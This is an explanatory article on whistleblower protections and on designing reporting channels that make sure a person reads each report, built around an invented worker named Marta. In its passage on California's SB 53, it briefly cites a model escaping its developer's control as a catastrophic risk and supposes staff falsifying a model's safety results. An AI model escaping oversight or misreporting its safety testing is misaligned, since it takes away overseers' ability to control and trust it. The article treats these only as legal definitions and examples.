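Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior management that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him. He missed Sarbanes-Oxley's 180-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because he had not reported to the SEC, as the Act's definition of a whistleblower requires.

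Most companies ask employees to report internally first, but under settled law an employee who does only that has Sarbanes-Oxley's protection without double back pay or six years to sue. To get those as well, she has to write to the SEC before the company retaliates, and she usually can't know when that will be. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids employers from using confidentiality agreements to stop her. *Whistleblowing* relays advice from the law firm Debevoise that companies check severance agreements, codes of conduct and even training materials against the rule.

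Under the Directive, people can report to a public authority without telling their employer. They can go to the press only if an earlier report to an authority brought no proper action in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if an authority seems likely to expose them or do nothing. In the UK, Marta could tell her employer or a regulator on an official list. She is also protected if she discloses the information when she asks her own lawyer for advice, which is a sensible first step.

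None of the five laws requires Marta to prove that she was right. She needs a reasonable belief, which she has because she watched her shift warm the valves. British courts also require a disclosure to contain information. Her sentence about the leaking valves does, but "testing here is a disgrace" probably doesn't.

Deadlines run from the date of the retaliation, not from the date of the report. If an employer dismissed someone on 1 March, the last day to complain would be 30 May under the aviation law, 31 May under the UK's three-month limit and 28 August under Sarbanes-Oxley. Parliament voted in 2025 to extend the British limit to six months, so claimants should check which limit applies to their case. A British worker who wants a tribunal to order interim pay while the case continues would have only until 8 March to apply, and many people wait longer than that for the result of an internal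 appeal.

### What the employee has to prove

A manager rarely writes down that he dismissed someone for complaining, so the burden of proof often decides the case. Under Sarbanes-Oxley and the aviation law, the employee has to show that her report contributed to the employer's action against her. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

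The Directive is more generous to the employee. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered a detriment, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves it had justified grounds.

All of these rules depend on the employer having known about the report. If software closed Marta's complaint and nobody read it, the company can say that whoever fired her didn't know about it. A missed report can therefore leave the danger in place and the reporter without legal protection.

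### How the Directive tells employers to receive a report

Of the laws in the table, only the Directive lays down in detail how an employer must handle a report. These are its requirements for internal channels, as the European Union set them out:

- The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days of receiving it.
- It must designate an impartial person or department to follow up. This can be the same person or department that receives reports. They must stay in contact with the reporter, ask for more information where necessary, and give feedback.
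- That person or department must follow up diligently. For anonymous reports, the duty applies only where national law provides for it.
- Feedback must arrive within three months of the acknowledgement. If the employer never sent one, the three months start when the seven days run out, so staying silent doesn't buy extra time.

If Marta reports on 1 March, she should have an acknowledgement by 8 March and feedback by 8 June at the latest.

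The channel must accept reports in writing, orally or both. Oral reports can be made by telephone or another voice system. If the person reporting asks to meet in person, the employer must arrange a meeting within a reasonable time. The right to a meeting appears in the sentence about oral reports, so a company that accepts only written reports might argue that it doesn't have to offer one. National laws differ on this point, and an employee should check her own country's law before relying on the right.

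Public authorities have similar duties, with slightly more flexibility. An authority can skip the acknowledgement if the reporter asks it to or if sending one could expose her. In justified cases, it can take up to six months to give feedback. It must also tell her the final outcome, which an employer does not have to do.

### Whether a person has to read it

None of these rules explicitly requires a person to read a report. The strongest support for such a duty is indirect and comes from the Directive, which requires public authorities to designate trained staff to receive reports, follow them up and keep in touch with reporters. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with a system in which software closes some reports before any of those staff see them.

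The wording for employers is weaker, because a "department" could receive reports through software and read only those the software passes on. A lawyer could reasonably argue that nobody can follow up diligently on a report they haven't read. That seems right, but it is an interpretation, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

The right to a meeting is more useful. The Directive's record-keeping rules describe it as a meeting with staff members, so a reporter who asks for one should get to tell a person what she saw. A meeting cannot guarantee direct human receipt, because that person may have no power to act and may record her account poorly. But the employer must let her check and correct the minutes, and she will have the name of someone who heard her.

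British and American law give a whistleblower less. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act does not require most employers to have a channel, and the American rule on audit committees lets them have someone else read the complaints.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. People often cite the regulation as a guarantee of human review. Article 22 would clearly be relevant if software suspended the quality manager because of Marta's report. It is much less clear that it applies when software closes the report, because that decision is about valves. Marta could argue that closing the report affects her significantly because she works beside the danger or loses the chance of protection, but that argument might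 fail.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an urgency score might count as a decision when handlers simply work down the list, even if a person formally closes each case. Showing a significant effect would still be a problem. Where Article 22's exceptions apply, the person often has a right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but Marta can't ask if she doesn't know that software closed her case. The UK passed a law in 2025 that loosens its version of the rule.

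A whistleblower in the EU should at least know when she is talking to a machine, because chatbots have had to tell users so since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If she is about to report a danger, she would do well to ask for a meeting when she sees that notice.

### Whether telling a chatbot counts as a report

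No court appears to have decided this either, so this analysis is an interpretation of the statutes. The answer probably depends on what the chatbot is for.

If the employer offers an automated system as a way to report, using it is much like filling in a web form. The Directive defines an internal report as communicating information on breaches within an organisation, without specifying who or what records it. British law treats a disclosure made through an employer-authorised procedure as a disclosure to the employer. Sarbanes-Oxley is a little harder to apply because it refers to a "person" with authority over the employee or authority to investigate. An employee would argue that she was reporting to such a person and that the software merely carried the message. A court would probably be reluctant to let a company escape liability by automating its own hotline.

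A policy assistant is riskier because the company has not offered it as a reporting channel, and Marta's question about whether staff may warm valves gives little information about a danger. If her manager later sees the question and punishes her for it, she may struggle to show that she reported anything.

A public chatbot on her own phone is the worst choice. It belongs to neither her employer nor an authority, so a report to it is unlikely to count as a protected disclosure under any of the five laws. She may also breach her duty of confidentiality by pasting in company documents, and her employer may be able to demand the conversation in a lawsuit. Dodd-Frank is the simplest case because it protects her only if she has reported to the SEC in writing.

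Employees can avoid most of this uncertainty. After using the company's chatbot, Marta can send the same text to a named person with authority over the matter and keep a dated copy. If she ever has to prove that the employer knew, that message will be far better evidence than a report made only to the chatbot.

### California's law for AI developers

Employees of AI companies have had an additional problem, because what worries them may be dangerous but legal. California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a breach of the law, but someone who thinks a new model could help to make a biological weapon may not be able to identify a breach.

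The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, partly fills that gap. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's safety and transparency rules.

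Both terms are defined narrowly. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

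Lawyers don't agree on who SB 53 protects. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Most readings of the law exclude contractors, although companies use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

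Suppose an engineer who builds advertising tools learns that colleagues have altered a model's safety results. If the company publishes the altered results, it may have made a false statement about catastrophic risk, which is illegal, and California's general law would protect the engineer who reports it. If the company publishes nothing and the model is dangerous, she has protection only if she counts as a covered employee. She would have to work this out under stress and probably without a lawyer.

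She can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the press is not a listed recipient.

### The anonymous channel and the directors

Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

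SB 53's rule matters for direct human receipt because it appears to require companies to send directors the disclosures themselves, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley lets an audit committee see only totals. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), says that companies must share "summaries". The statute uses that word in several other rules but not in this one, which suggests that the legislators didn't mean summaries here. Until a court or the Attorney General settles the question, a company that sends its directors only summaries can cite the firm's reading, but one that sends the original reports would comply under either reading.

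Even on the stricter reading, the rule does not require any director to read the reports, and one made early in a quarter could wait nearly three months. The rule also does not forbid using software to sort reports first. Someone has to notice that a report accuses an officer before they can keep it from that officer.

The Institute for Law & AI points out other weaknesses. SB 53 does not define "reasonable", so the company's own lawyers could run the channel. It also does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which may not be hard if only a dozen people can use the channel. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who is sincere but has weak grounds could therefore use the channel as intended and still lose a retaliation case if the company identifies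 her.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company of this size, but a lawsuit is a bigger threat. The employee gets the same favorable burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley and can ask a court for an immediate order against the retaliation. The order stays in force while the developer appeals. In deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence.

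From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports his office has reviewed. The annual report will be the first official indication of whether anyone uses the law.

### What developers' own policies promise

Company policies can name a recipient where the law doesn't. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, if they thought the company was breaching it. Reports about that officer's conduct could go to one or more board members. For other reports, the board was to receive regular updates on substantiated cases of material noncompliance.

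This is better than a general mailbox because an employee knows who will read the report and who else can read it if that person is the problem. But the officer who would investigate most complaints about the policy is also responsible for its success, and he need not pass on complaints he considers unproven. Wells Fargo's directors would have learned little from the substantiated cases alone.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 referred employees to a separate policy on raising concerns and said the company would track and appropriately investigate reports of noncompliance. It did not name a person who would receive those reports. Companies revise these documents often, so an employee should check the current version for a name or job title, a second recipient in case the first is involved, and a statement of what the board sees. A promise in a policy may also be hard to enforce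 in court, so the statute is a safer basis for deciding what to risk.

### Reporting under the EU's AI Act

Anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI models can report breaches of the EU's AI Act to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces it. So can people connected to the AI systems that the office supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can stay anonymous while they write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

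The AI Office also has a complaints tool for the general public, which is easy to pick by mistake. That tool requires identification and contact details, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An engineer who fills it in by mistake could give up her anonymity.

The office is to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until 2 August 2026, the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic protection from retaliation. Since then, the Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches, with two limits.

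The Directive protects people who report breaches, and much of the Act does not yet apply. The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have been postponed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Someone who reports today that such a system would break those rules has a weaker claim to protection than someone who reports a provider of a general-purpose model, because the office can already enforce that provider's obligations.

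Geography also limits the protection. An engineer in San Francisco can probably use the tool if her employer sells its model in Europe, but the protection comes from the national laws of EU countries. A French or German court probably could not help her if a Californian company dismissed her in California. SB 53 may not protect her for using it either, because its list of recipients includes federal and state authorities but no foreign ones. She would do better to report to the Attorney General first and then use the tool.

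### The American bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give people in AI companies a federal claim. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with supporters from both parties, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which describes the bill as still pending. Unanimous consent is quick, but a single senator can block it by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

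The bill is broader than SB 53. It would cover contractors and former employees and would not set a minimum number of deaths. It would protect reports to a supervisor, a regulator or any member of Congress, and offer double back pay. Employees would have at least six years to claim, and could not lose their rights through a contract.

Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, identify serious gaps in it. The bill protects reports about a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. At Wells Fargo, managers could have pointed to thousands of dismissals. The bill also omits breaches of state law, although most American rules for AI developers are currently state laws. And it may not protect researchers at outside organisations who test a developer's models but aren't its employees or contractors,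 even though they are well placed to notice if the developer publishes only the flattering results.

Congress could also weaken California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal, would replace the state's frontier safety law with federal rules, according to the office of one of its authors. The bill has not passed either. SB 53's employee protections are in the state's Labor Code, separate from its safety rules, and it is unclear whether they would survive. If they did, they would cover fewer reports, because some of the protections depend on breaches of those safety rules.

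### Whether protection and rewards work

These laws are meant to make people more willing to report and to limit the harm they suffer if they do. There is better evidence on how much harm whistleblowers suffer than on whether the laws reduce it.

In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects unclear records in some cases. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of them, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, so some predate the laws above, and the researchers did not compare protected employees with unprotected ones.

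The cases are a random sample, but only from lists of notable whistleblowers. The sample leaves out people silenced early by retaliation and people whose employers thanked them and fixed the problem, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a larger study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, had similar results. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person was dismissed, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. These were also prominent cases, since the frauds had become public.

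An employee with a legal claim may still lose. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley and found that employees won 3.6% of the cases decided by Labor Department investigators and 6.5% of those that went on to a judge. Some of the claims must have been weak, and strong ones may have been settled, but Moberly attributed much of the low rate to officials reading the law narrowly and enforcing deadlines strictly. Congress has since extended the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline from 90 days to 180 and widened the law's coverage, so these figures are a poor guide to an employee's chances now. The strict enforcement Moberly found is still a good reason to check the deadline on the first day.

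The evidence that rewards encourage reporting is stronger. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can also receive a share, and this happens often in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so money may not explain the whole gap.

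Beri and Baker found a financial motive in 27% of their cases, although only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them. They cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which concluded from experiments that rewards make people more likely to report. The review found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens the wish to do right. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had that wish. Beri and Baker still favour rewards, and think AI whistleblowers may need a larger share than the SEC offers because they could be giving up unusually lucrative careers.

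A potential reporter can't count on a reward. The SEC made awards to 47 people in the year to September 2024, though it receives thousands of tips annually. Rewards also depend on a penalty, so they suit reports of fraud better than warnings of danger. If Marta's warning leads the company to fix the valves before anyone is hurt, there may be no penalty to share. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers AI employees a reward.

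## Making sure a person receives the whole report

Very few of the laws that protect Marta require anyone to read her reports. An employer who wants a person to read them has to design the channel to make sure that happens. Most of the safeguards are procedures that mainly take up somebody's time. Encryption, signed receipts and logs take more work to set up, and they matter most where someone with access to the system might interfere with a report.

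### Keeping the original beside the summary

The channel should save what Marta typed, or the recording of her call, in a form nobody can edit. When a recipient opens the case, the original should appear first, with any summary, translation or label next to it. If the summary leaves out the leak, the recipient can still learn about it from the original.

Sending the recipient the whole report takes them a few more minutes to read. It doesn't help if they skip to the summary, so the system should hide the summary until they have written a first note. It also can't provide information the reporter never mentioned.

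Case software may allow more editing than a buyer expects. GlobaLeaks, an open-source whistleblowing platform, lets recipients with the right permissions mask parts of a report and then redact them permanently. This is useful for removing a colleague's medical details, but it could also remove details an investigator needs. A company should redact copies and keep the original unchanged.

If nobody records a call, the handler's written version is the only record, so the reporter needs to check it. A handler who takes a report by phone or in person can type it into GlobaLeaks and give the reporter a one-time code to log in, verify the text and add evidence. Marta could have used a code like this to correct "employee disagrees with valve test procedure", if she still trusted the company enough to log in.

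### Two recipients who do not depend on each other

If two people receive the original report at the same time, one can still act on it if the other forgets it, misjudges it or wants to bury it. This works only if neither recipient answers to the other or can remove the other's access. A second recipient doubles the reading time and adds a person who could reveal the reporter's identity.

Two recipients may still both fail to act on a report, either because they are loyal to the accused manager or because each assumes the other is dealing with it. A recipient of Michael Bacon's email at Wells Fargo made that assumption. Each recipient should therefore have to respond separately.

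Software settings can undermine recipients' independence from each other. GlobaLeaks has optional functions that let one recipient revoke another's access to a report or permanently delete the report. An employer should switch both off. A report's status also changes from "New" to "Opened" when any recipient opens it, so it doesn't show whether anyone else has.

On GitHub, GlobaLeaks users asked the developers to stop sending "unread" reminders once one recipient had opened a report. Some recipients were getting daily e-mails about reports their colleagues had already read, and the users feared that recipients would stop using the reminders. The developers refused because some recipients work independently to watch for conflicts of interest. They were right to keep the reminders, but the users had a point too, because the e-mails were generic and did not identify the report. A reminder with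 a case number would be harder to ignore.

### An acknowledgement that quotes the report

Hospitals have a similar problem with test results. According to *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, fewer than 75% of patients with an abnormal cancer screen receive follow-up care. One largely preventable reason is that the result never reaches the clinician who ordered the test.

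A message can reach a person and still not be acted on. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes cases from the US health system for veterans. One clinician received a note asking for a correction to an order and signed off on the note without making the correction. Another went through several results at once, missed a positive stool test and so did not order a colonoscopy. These cases don't show how often this happens.

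A click on "I have read this" is therefore weak evidence. A better acknowledgement is signed and dated by a named person and mentions a detail of the report. For example, one of the recipients might write to Marta, "You say that the valves leak below minus ten and pass once your shift has warmed them. Which batches did you warm?" She can then tell whether the recipient has understood, and object if they haven't.

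The signature doesn't prevent a language model from writing the same sentence, but it makes a named person responsible for claiming to have read the report. If Marta doubts the claim, she can ask to speak to that person. An acknowledgement doesn't commit anyone to act.

A reply to the reporter takes perhaps five minutes to write. It should go through the reporting channel, because an e-mail about, for example, leaking valves sent to the reporter's work account could expose her.

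### A timer that sends an unread report to someone else

Recipients fall ill, go on leave and change jobs. In one of the veterans' hospital cases, biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave and nobody was covering her inbox. In another, a clinician covering for a colleague received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result.

In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, clinicians rated a standard procedure for absences as the most helpful possible remedy, followed by electronic verification that someone had reviewed the result. These ratings are opinions, not measured effects, but they fit what happened at the FDA, where the job of running the whistleblower inbox had been vacant for over a year.

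A timer starts when the report arrives. If the recipient hasn't acknowledged the report by the deadline, the system sends the original to another person. Some reminders go to the original recipient instead. According to *SpeakUp's What kind of email notifications will I receive*, the hotline vendor's 72-hour reminder goes to the manager or handler who hasn't responded to the report. If that person is on leave, the reminder stays in the same inbox as the report.

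Other software does escalate overdue items to management. *MawidaBP's User notifications* describes a tool for internal auditors that can notify the next level of management each week that an overdue issue goes unanswered. But the count restarts whenever someone updates the implementation date, so a manager could postpone escalation indefinitely by repeatedly setting a later date. In a whistleblower channel, escalation could also send the report to the person accused.

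A timer for reports should stop only when the recipient acknowledges the report, and nobody should be able to reset it. If it runs out, it should alert a named deputy outside the department concerned. The main drawbacks are some false alarms and the work of keeping the list of deputies up to date. A timer does not ensure that the deputy is competent, and it does not start if the report never arrives.

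### Closing a report with a name and a reason

Only a person, not software, should close a report, and that person should have to record their name and a reason that addresses the danger. The other recipient can check a reason like "We tested ten valves at minus 15 and none leaked," but not "no further action." A menu of standard reasons would defeat the purpose. One line is enough for spam, so the rule adds little work.

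Requiring a person to give a reason for closing each report stops software from closing reports silently and discourages people from closing many at once. Someone could still give a bad reason, so the other recipient should be able to reopen the case.

Reports can also disappear without anyone closing them. GlobaLeaks automatically gives each report an expiry date, based on a retention period the administrator chooses. Limits like this protect reporters, because old data can leak. Recipients can extend the date only if they have noticed the report, so an employer should make sure that no report can expire unread.

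### A person on the telephone or in the room

The word "hotline" no longer implies that a person answers. EthicsPortal says that FaceUp sells one version with human operators, one with a fixed script and one with an AI agent, and that SpeakUp also markets an AI voice agent. A buyer should have the vendor state in writing who or what answers calls and how a caller can reach a person.

In a conversation, the listener can ask about anything the whistleblower left out, and the whistleblower can check that the listener understands. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*, interviewed five reporters and editors at The Guardian, who all preferred to build trust with sources by meeting in person. The sample is small, and journalists, unlike employers, can't fire their sources.

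A reporter who meets someone in person is no longer anonymous to them, and colleagues might see her go in. The meeting should be optional and held away from the plant. If 400 of a company's 2,000 yearly reports came by phone and each call took 45 minutes (invented figures), answering them would take 300 hours a year.

### A report that arrives on Monday at 09:00

Suppose Marta's company has two recipients: Ruth, an independent director, and Daniel, an outside lawyer. Ruth's deputy is Amira, a retired brake engineer. Each recipient has a 24-hour timer. Ruth is on a two-week holiday and has forgotten to tell anyone. (The people and times are invented.)

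| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Marta submits her report. Ruth and Daniel each receive the original, and a timer starts for each of them. |
| Monday 14:00 | Daniel reads it and asks Marta which batches her shift warmed. His timer stops, but Ruth's keeps running. |
| Monday 17:30 | Marta replies with the batch numbers. |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Ruth's timer runs out. The system sends the original to Amira and starts a timer for her. |
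| Tuesday 10:30 | Amira reads it, realises that the brakes could fail in cold weather, and acknowledges it. |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Amira and Daniel agree to have an outside engineer test the valves cold, and ask the company to hold its shipments. |

A person reads the report after five hours. If Ruth had been the only recipient, the wait would have been 25 and a half hours, and without a timer it would have been two weeks. A 72-hour reminder would have reached Ruth's unattended inbox on Thursday morning.

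If Daniel's acknowledgement had stopped both timers, nobody with engineering knowledge would have read the report on Tuesday. Daniel had read it carefully and asked a good question, but he might have treated it as a dispute about test procedures.

The company also has to decide whether the timer counts only working hours. If it ran only from 09:00 to 17:00 on working days, a 24-hour timer started at 09:00 on Monday would end at 17:00 on Wednesday. A timer for serious reports should run overnight and at weekends. For a danger that could kill someone within hours, even 24 hours is too long, and the form should include an instruction to phone.

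### Why two readers need the original

Suppose each of the two recipients misses the danger in 5% of serious reports. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 0.25% of those reports (0.05 × 0.05). A company with 20 serious reports a year would miss an average of one a year with one recipient, and one every 20 years with two.

Now suppose that both recipients read only a summary, and that the software leaves the danger out of 5% of its summaries. Neither recipient can notice the omission, so both miss the danger in all of those reports and the second recipient doesn't help. If each also independently misses the danger in 5% of the good summaries, both miss it in 5% + 95% × 0.25%, or about 5.24%, of all reports.

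Most pairs of readers will be somewhere in between. The table shows what happens over 20 years, or 400 serious reports, if the first recipient misses 5% of them. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that the second recipient misses a report the first has missed | Share that both miss | Missed reports in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 1 |
| 20% | 1% | 4 |
| 100% (same faulty summary) | 5% | 20 |

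Two people can make the same mistakes even if both read the original. For example, two lawyers may both fail to see why a cold leak matters in a brake. A company should therefore choose recipients with different backgrounds and have each write down a first view before they talk.

### Encrypting a report for its recipient

These procedures assume that the report arrives intact. Someone who controls the server could read reports as they arrive, or install software that discards inconvenient ones. Encrypting reports can make it much harder to filter them by content.

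In end-to-end encryption, the recipient has two matching keys, which are very long numbers. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it. If Marta's phone locks her report with Ruth's public key before sending it, every machine in between handles only scrambled text, so no program on those machines can summarise the report or down-rank it for mentioning a manager.

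GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop, a system that newsrooms use to receive documents from anonymous sources, both encrypt reports, but neither yet does so end to end. *GlobaLeaks' Encryption protocol* describes these steps:

1. When a recipient first logs in and chooses a password, the server generates their key pair. It stores the private key locked with a secret derived from the password.
2. When someone submits a report, the server generates a separate key pair for that report and encrypts the text, the attachments and related data.
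3. The server stores a copy of the report's private key for each recipient, locked with that recipient's public key.

SecureDrop sources connect through Tor Browser, which hides their network address. The server encrypts each submission as it arrives, and journalists decrypt it in an environment without internet access, according to SecureDrop.

In both systems, the server encrypts submissions, so it briefly holds the readable text. *SecureDrop's Threat Model* acknowledges that an attacker who controls the main server could read submissions as they come in, and might find others from the past 24 hours in its memory. *The Intercept's Why we reinstalled SecureDrop (2017)* describes a flaw in the installation process that could have let an attacker read messages and documents, but not learn sources' network addresses.

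If a company's hotline software encrypts reports for their recipients, someone without a recipient's key cannot search the stored reports or run a new classifier over them. But whoever controls the server could still run a classifier on new reports before the software encrypts them.

The Guardian's Secure Messaging, which the newspaper launched in its news app in June 2025 (Gardner, 2025), encrypts messages on the sender's phone. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that the app encrypts each message with the journalist's key and then again with the key of a server at the newspaper. The server removes the outer layer of encryption and passes the message on without being able to read it.

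SecureDrop is also moving towards end-to-end encryption. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents an end-to-end encrypted design and analyses its security mathematically. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which maintains SecureDrop, planned to start integrating the design in 2026.

Encrypting in a web browser is difficult. Myers (2025), in *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop*, explains that the page would need JavaScript, which SecureDrop asks sources to turn off for their safety. The browser also downloads the page's code from the server on every visit. *Trust on Reload* (2026) warns that a malicious or hacked server could send code that steals the keys and leaves no trace. The Freedom of the Press Foundation is developing WEBCAT, a tool that would let browsers verify the code, according to its *SecureDrop looking back at 2025*. An app is easier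 to check because experts can examine the package before people install it.

Marta's phone also has to use Ruth's public key. If the vendor's server supplied its own key instead, the vendor could read everything. An auditor should compare the key in the app with the one Ruth holds.

With encryption, a recipient who forgets their password can no longer open a report. GlobaLeaks gives each user a recovery key and offers an optional escrow key that lets an administrator restore access. It recommends the escrow key as protection against lost passwords, but advises against it where only recipients should be able to read reports. Having two recipients makes the escrow key less necessary, because if one loses access, the other can still open the report. Recipients also have to log in once before they can receive reports, so a director who accepts the role but never activates the account gets none.

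SecureDrop's software is free, but the hardware normally costs $2,000 to $3,000. The developers advise setting aside at least a week to install and test it, and training takes at least another day. The Guardian found the system too complex to give its journalists direct access, so a small team passes messages between them and their sources, which delays replies. An employer that copied this arrangement would add a handler between the whistleblower and the person able to act.

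### A receipt that the reporter keeps

A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from any text, and changing a single word produces a different fingerprint. A person can sign something with their private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A signed receipt contains the fingerprint of Marta's report, the time, and a signature. If the company later claims that her report never mentioned a leak, she can calculate the fingerprint of her own copy and show that it matches the one in the receipt.

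GlobaLeaks gives each reporter a random 16-digit number that it calls a receipt, and SecureDrop gives each source a seven-word passphrase. Reporters can use these codes to return and read replies, but can't use them to prove that a report existed if somebody deletes it.

A receipt signed by the server proves only that the report reached the server. If Ruth signed it instead, her signature would be good evidence that the report reached her, which would help Marta in a retaliation case, though it wouldn't prove that Ruth read the report.

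The receipt is dangerous for the same reason, since anyone who finds it on Marta's phone can tell that she made a report. SecureDrop is meant to leave no such trace on a source's computer, and Berra and colleagues designed their protocol to minimise incriminating evidence. The channel should therefore let reporters decline a receipt. Someone who has given her name risks little by keeping one, but an anonymous reporter might leave hers with a lawyer.

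A company that can't get signed receipts from its vendor can have the recipient send a dated letter with a copy of the report attached. The letter is easier to forge than a digital signature, but it is far better than no receipt.

### A log in which deletions show

Numbering reports in order is the simplest way to reveal a deletion. If the recipient gets reports 41 and 43, they can ask what happened to 42. But an administrator could renumber the reports to hide the gap.

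A chained log makes it harder to remove an entry unnoticed. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone removes entry 42, the fingerprint in entry 43 no longer matches the entry it follows. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the removal by recalculating every later entry. The system can expose this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside lawyer every evening, because a rewritten log would not match the fingerprints the lawyer already has.

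A log can't show that somebody discarded a report before it was logged. But if Marta has a signed receipt with no matching entry in the log, that would show the report is missing. The log also needs to be on a separate system from the reports because, according to SecureDrop's threat model, an attacker with full control of the main server can change or delete anything on it, including its logs.

*Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski et al., 2026) proposes a reporting system for the EU directive that is built around an auditable log and divides trust among several organisations. In a dispute, auditors could check whether handlers followed the procedure and, separately, whether they judged the case properly. The second check is useful because a badly judged case could still pass the first. The paper is a preprint, and the system has no record of use in real organisations.

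Real logs also have bugs. An outside audit in June and contributions from users confirmed 29 vulnerabilities in GlobaLeaks, some of which affected the completeness of its audit log or the anonymity of reporters. Two were high-severity and none were critical, and the developers have fixed them all, according to GlobaLeaks (2026). *X41 D-Sec's Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*, from February 2026, found that an attacker who had already taken over one component of the new journalist app could read, change or delete data. Publishing these findings counts in favour of both projects, since a vendor that publishes no audits may have just as many flaws. But employers benefit from the fixes only if they install updates promptly.

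### What these safeguards leave open

A server that can't read Marta's report can't single it out by its content, but it could still discard every report, or one in three at random. Reporters would notice that no acknowledgement came, though an anonymous reporter might have nobody to tell. A phone number or postal address that doesn't depend on the server gives reporters another way to make contact, and sending test reports can reveal the loss.

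Software can also select reports without analyzing their content, by using metadata such as when a report arrived, how long it is and which plant's web page it came from. For example, a rule could delay every report from the valve plant until after the next delivery. GlobaLeaks pads files by about 5%, which hides their exact size but not the difference between a sentence and a folder of photographs.

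Every copy of the Guardian's app regularly sends messages of the same length, nearly all of them decoys, so an observer can't tell who is writing to a journalist. A newspaper with many readers can hide a source this way more easily than a factory with 200 employees can. The fixed length also rules out attachments, such as the temperature readings Marta would probably want to send.

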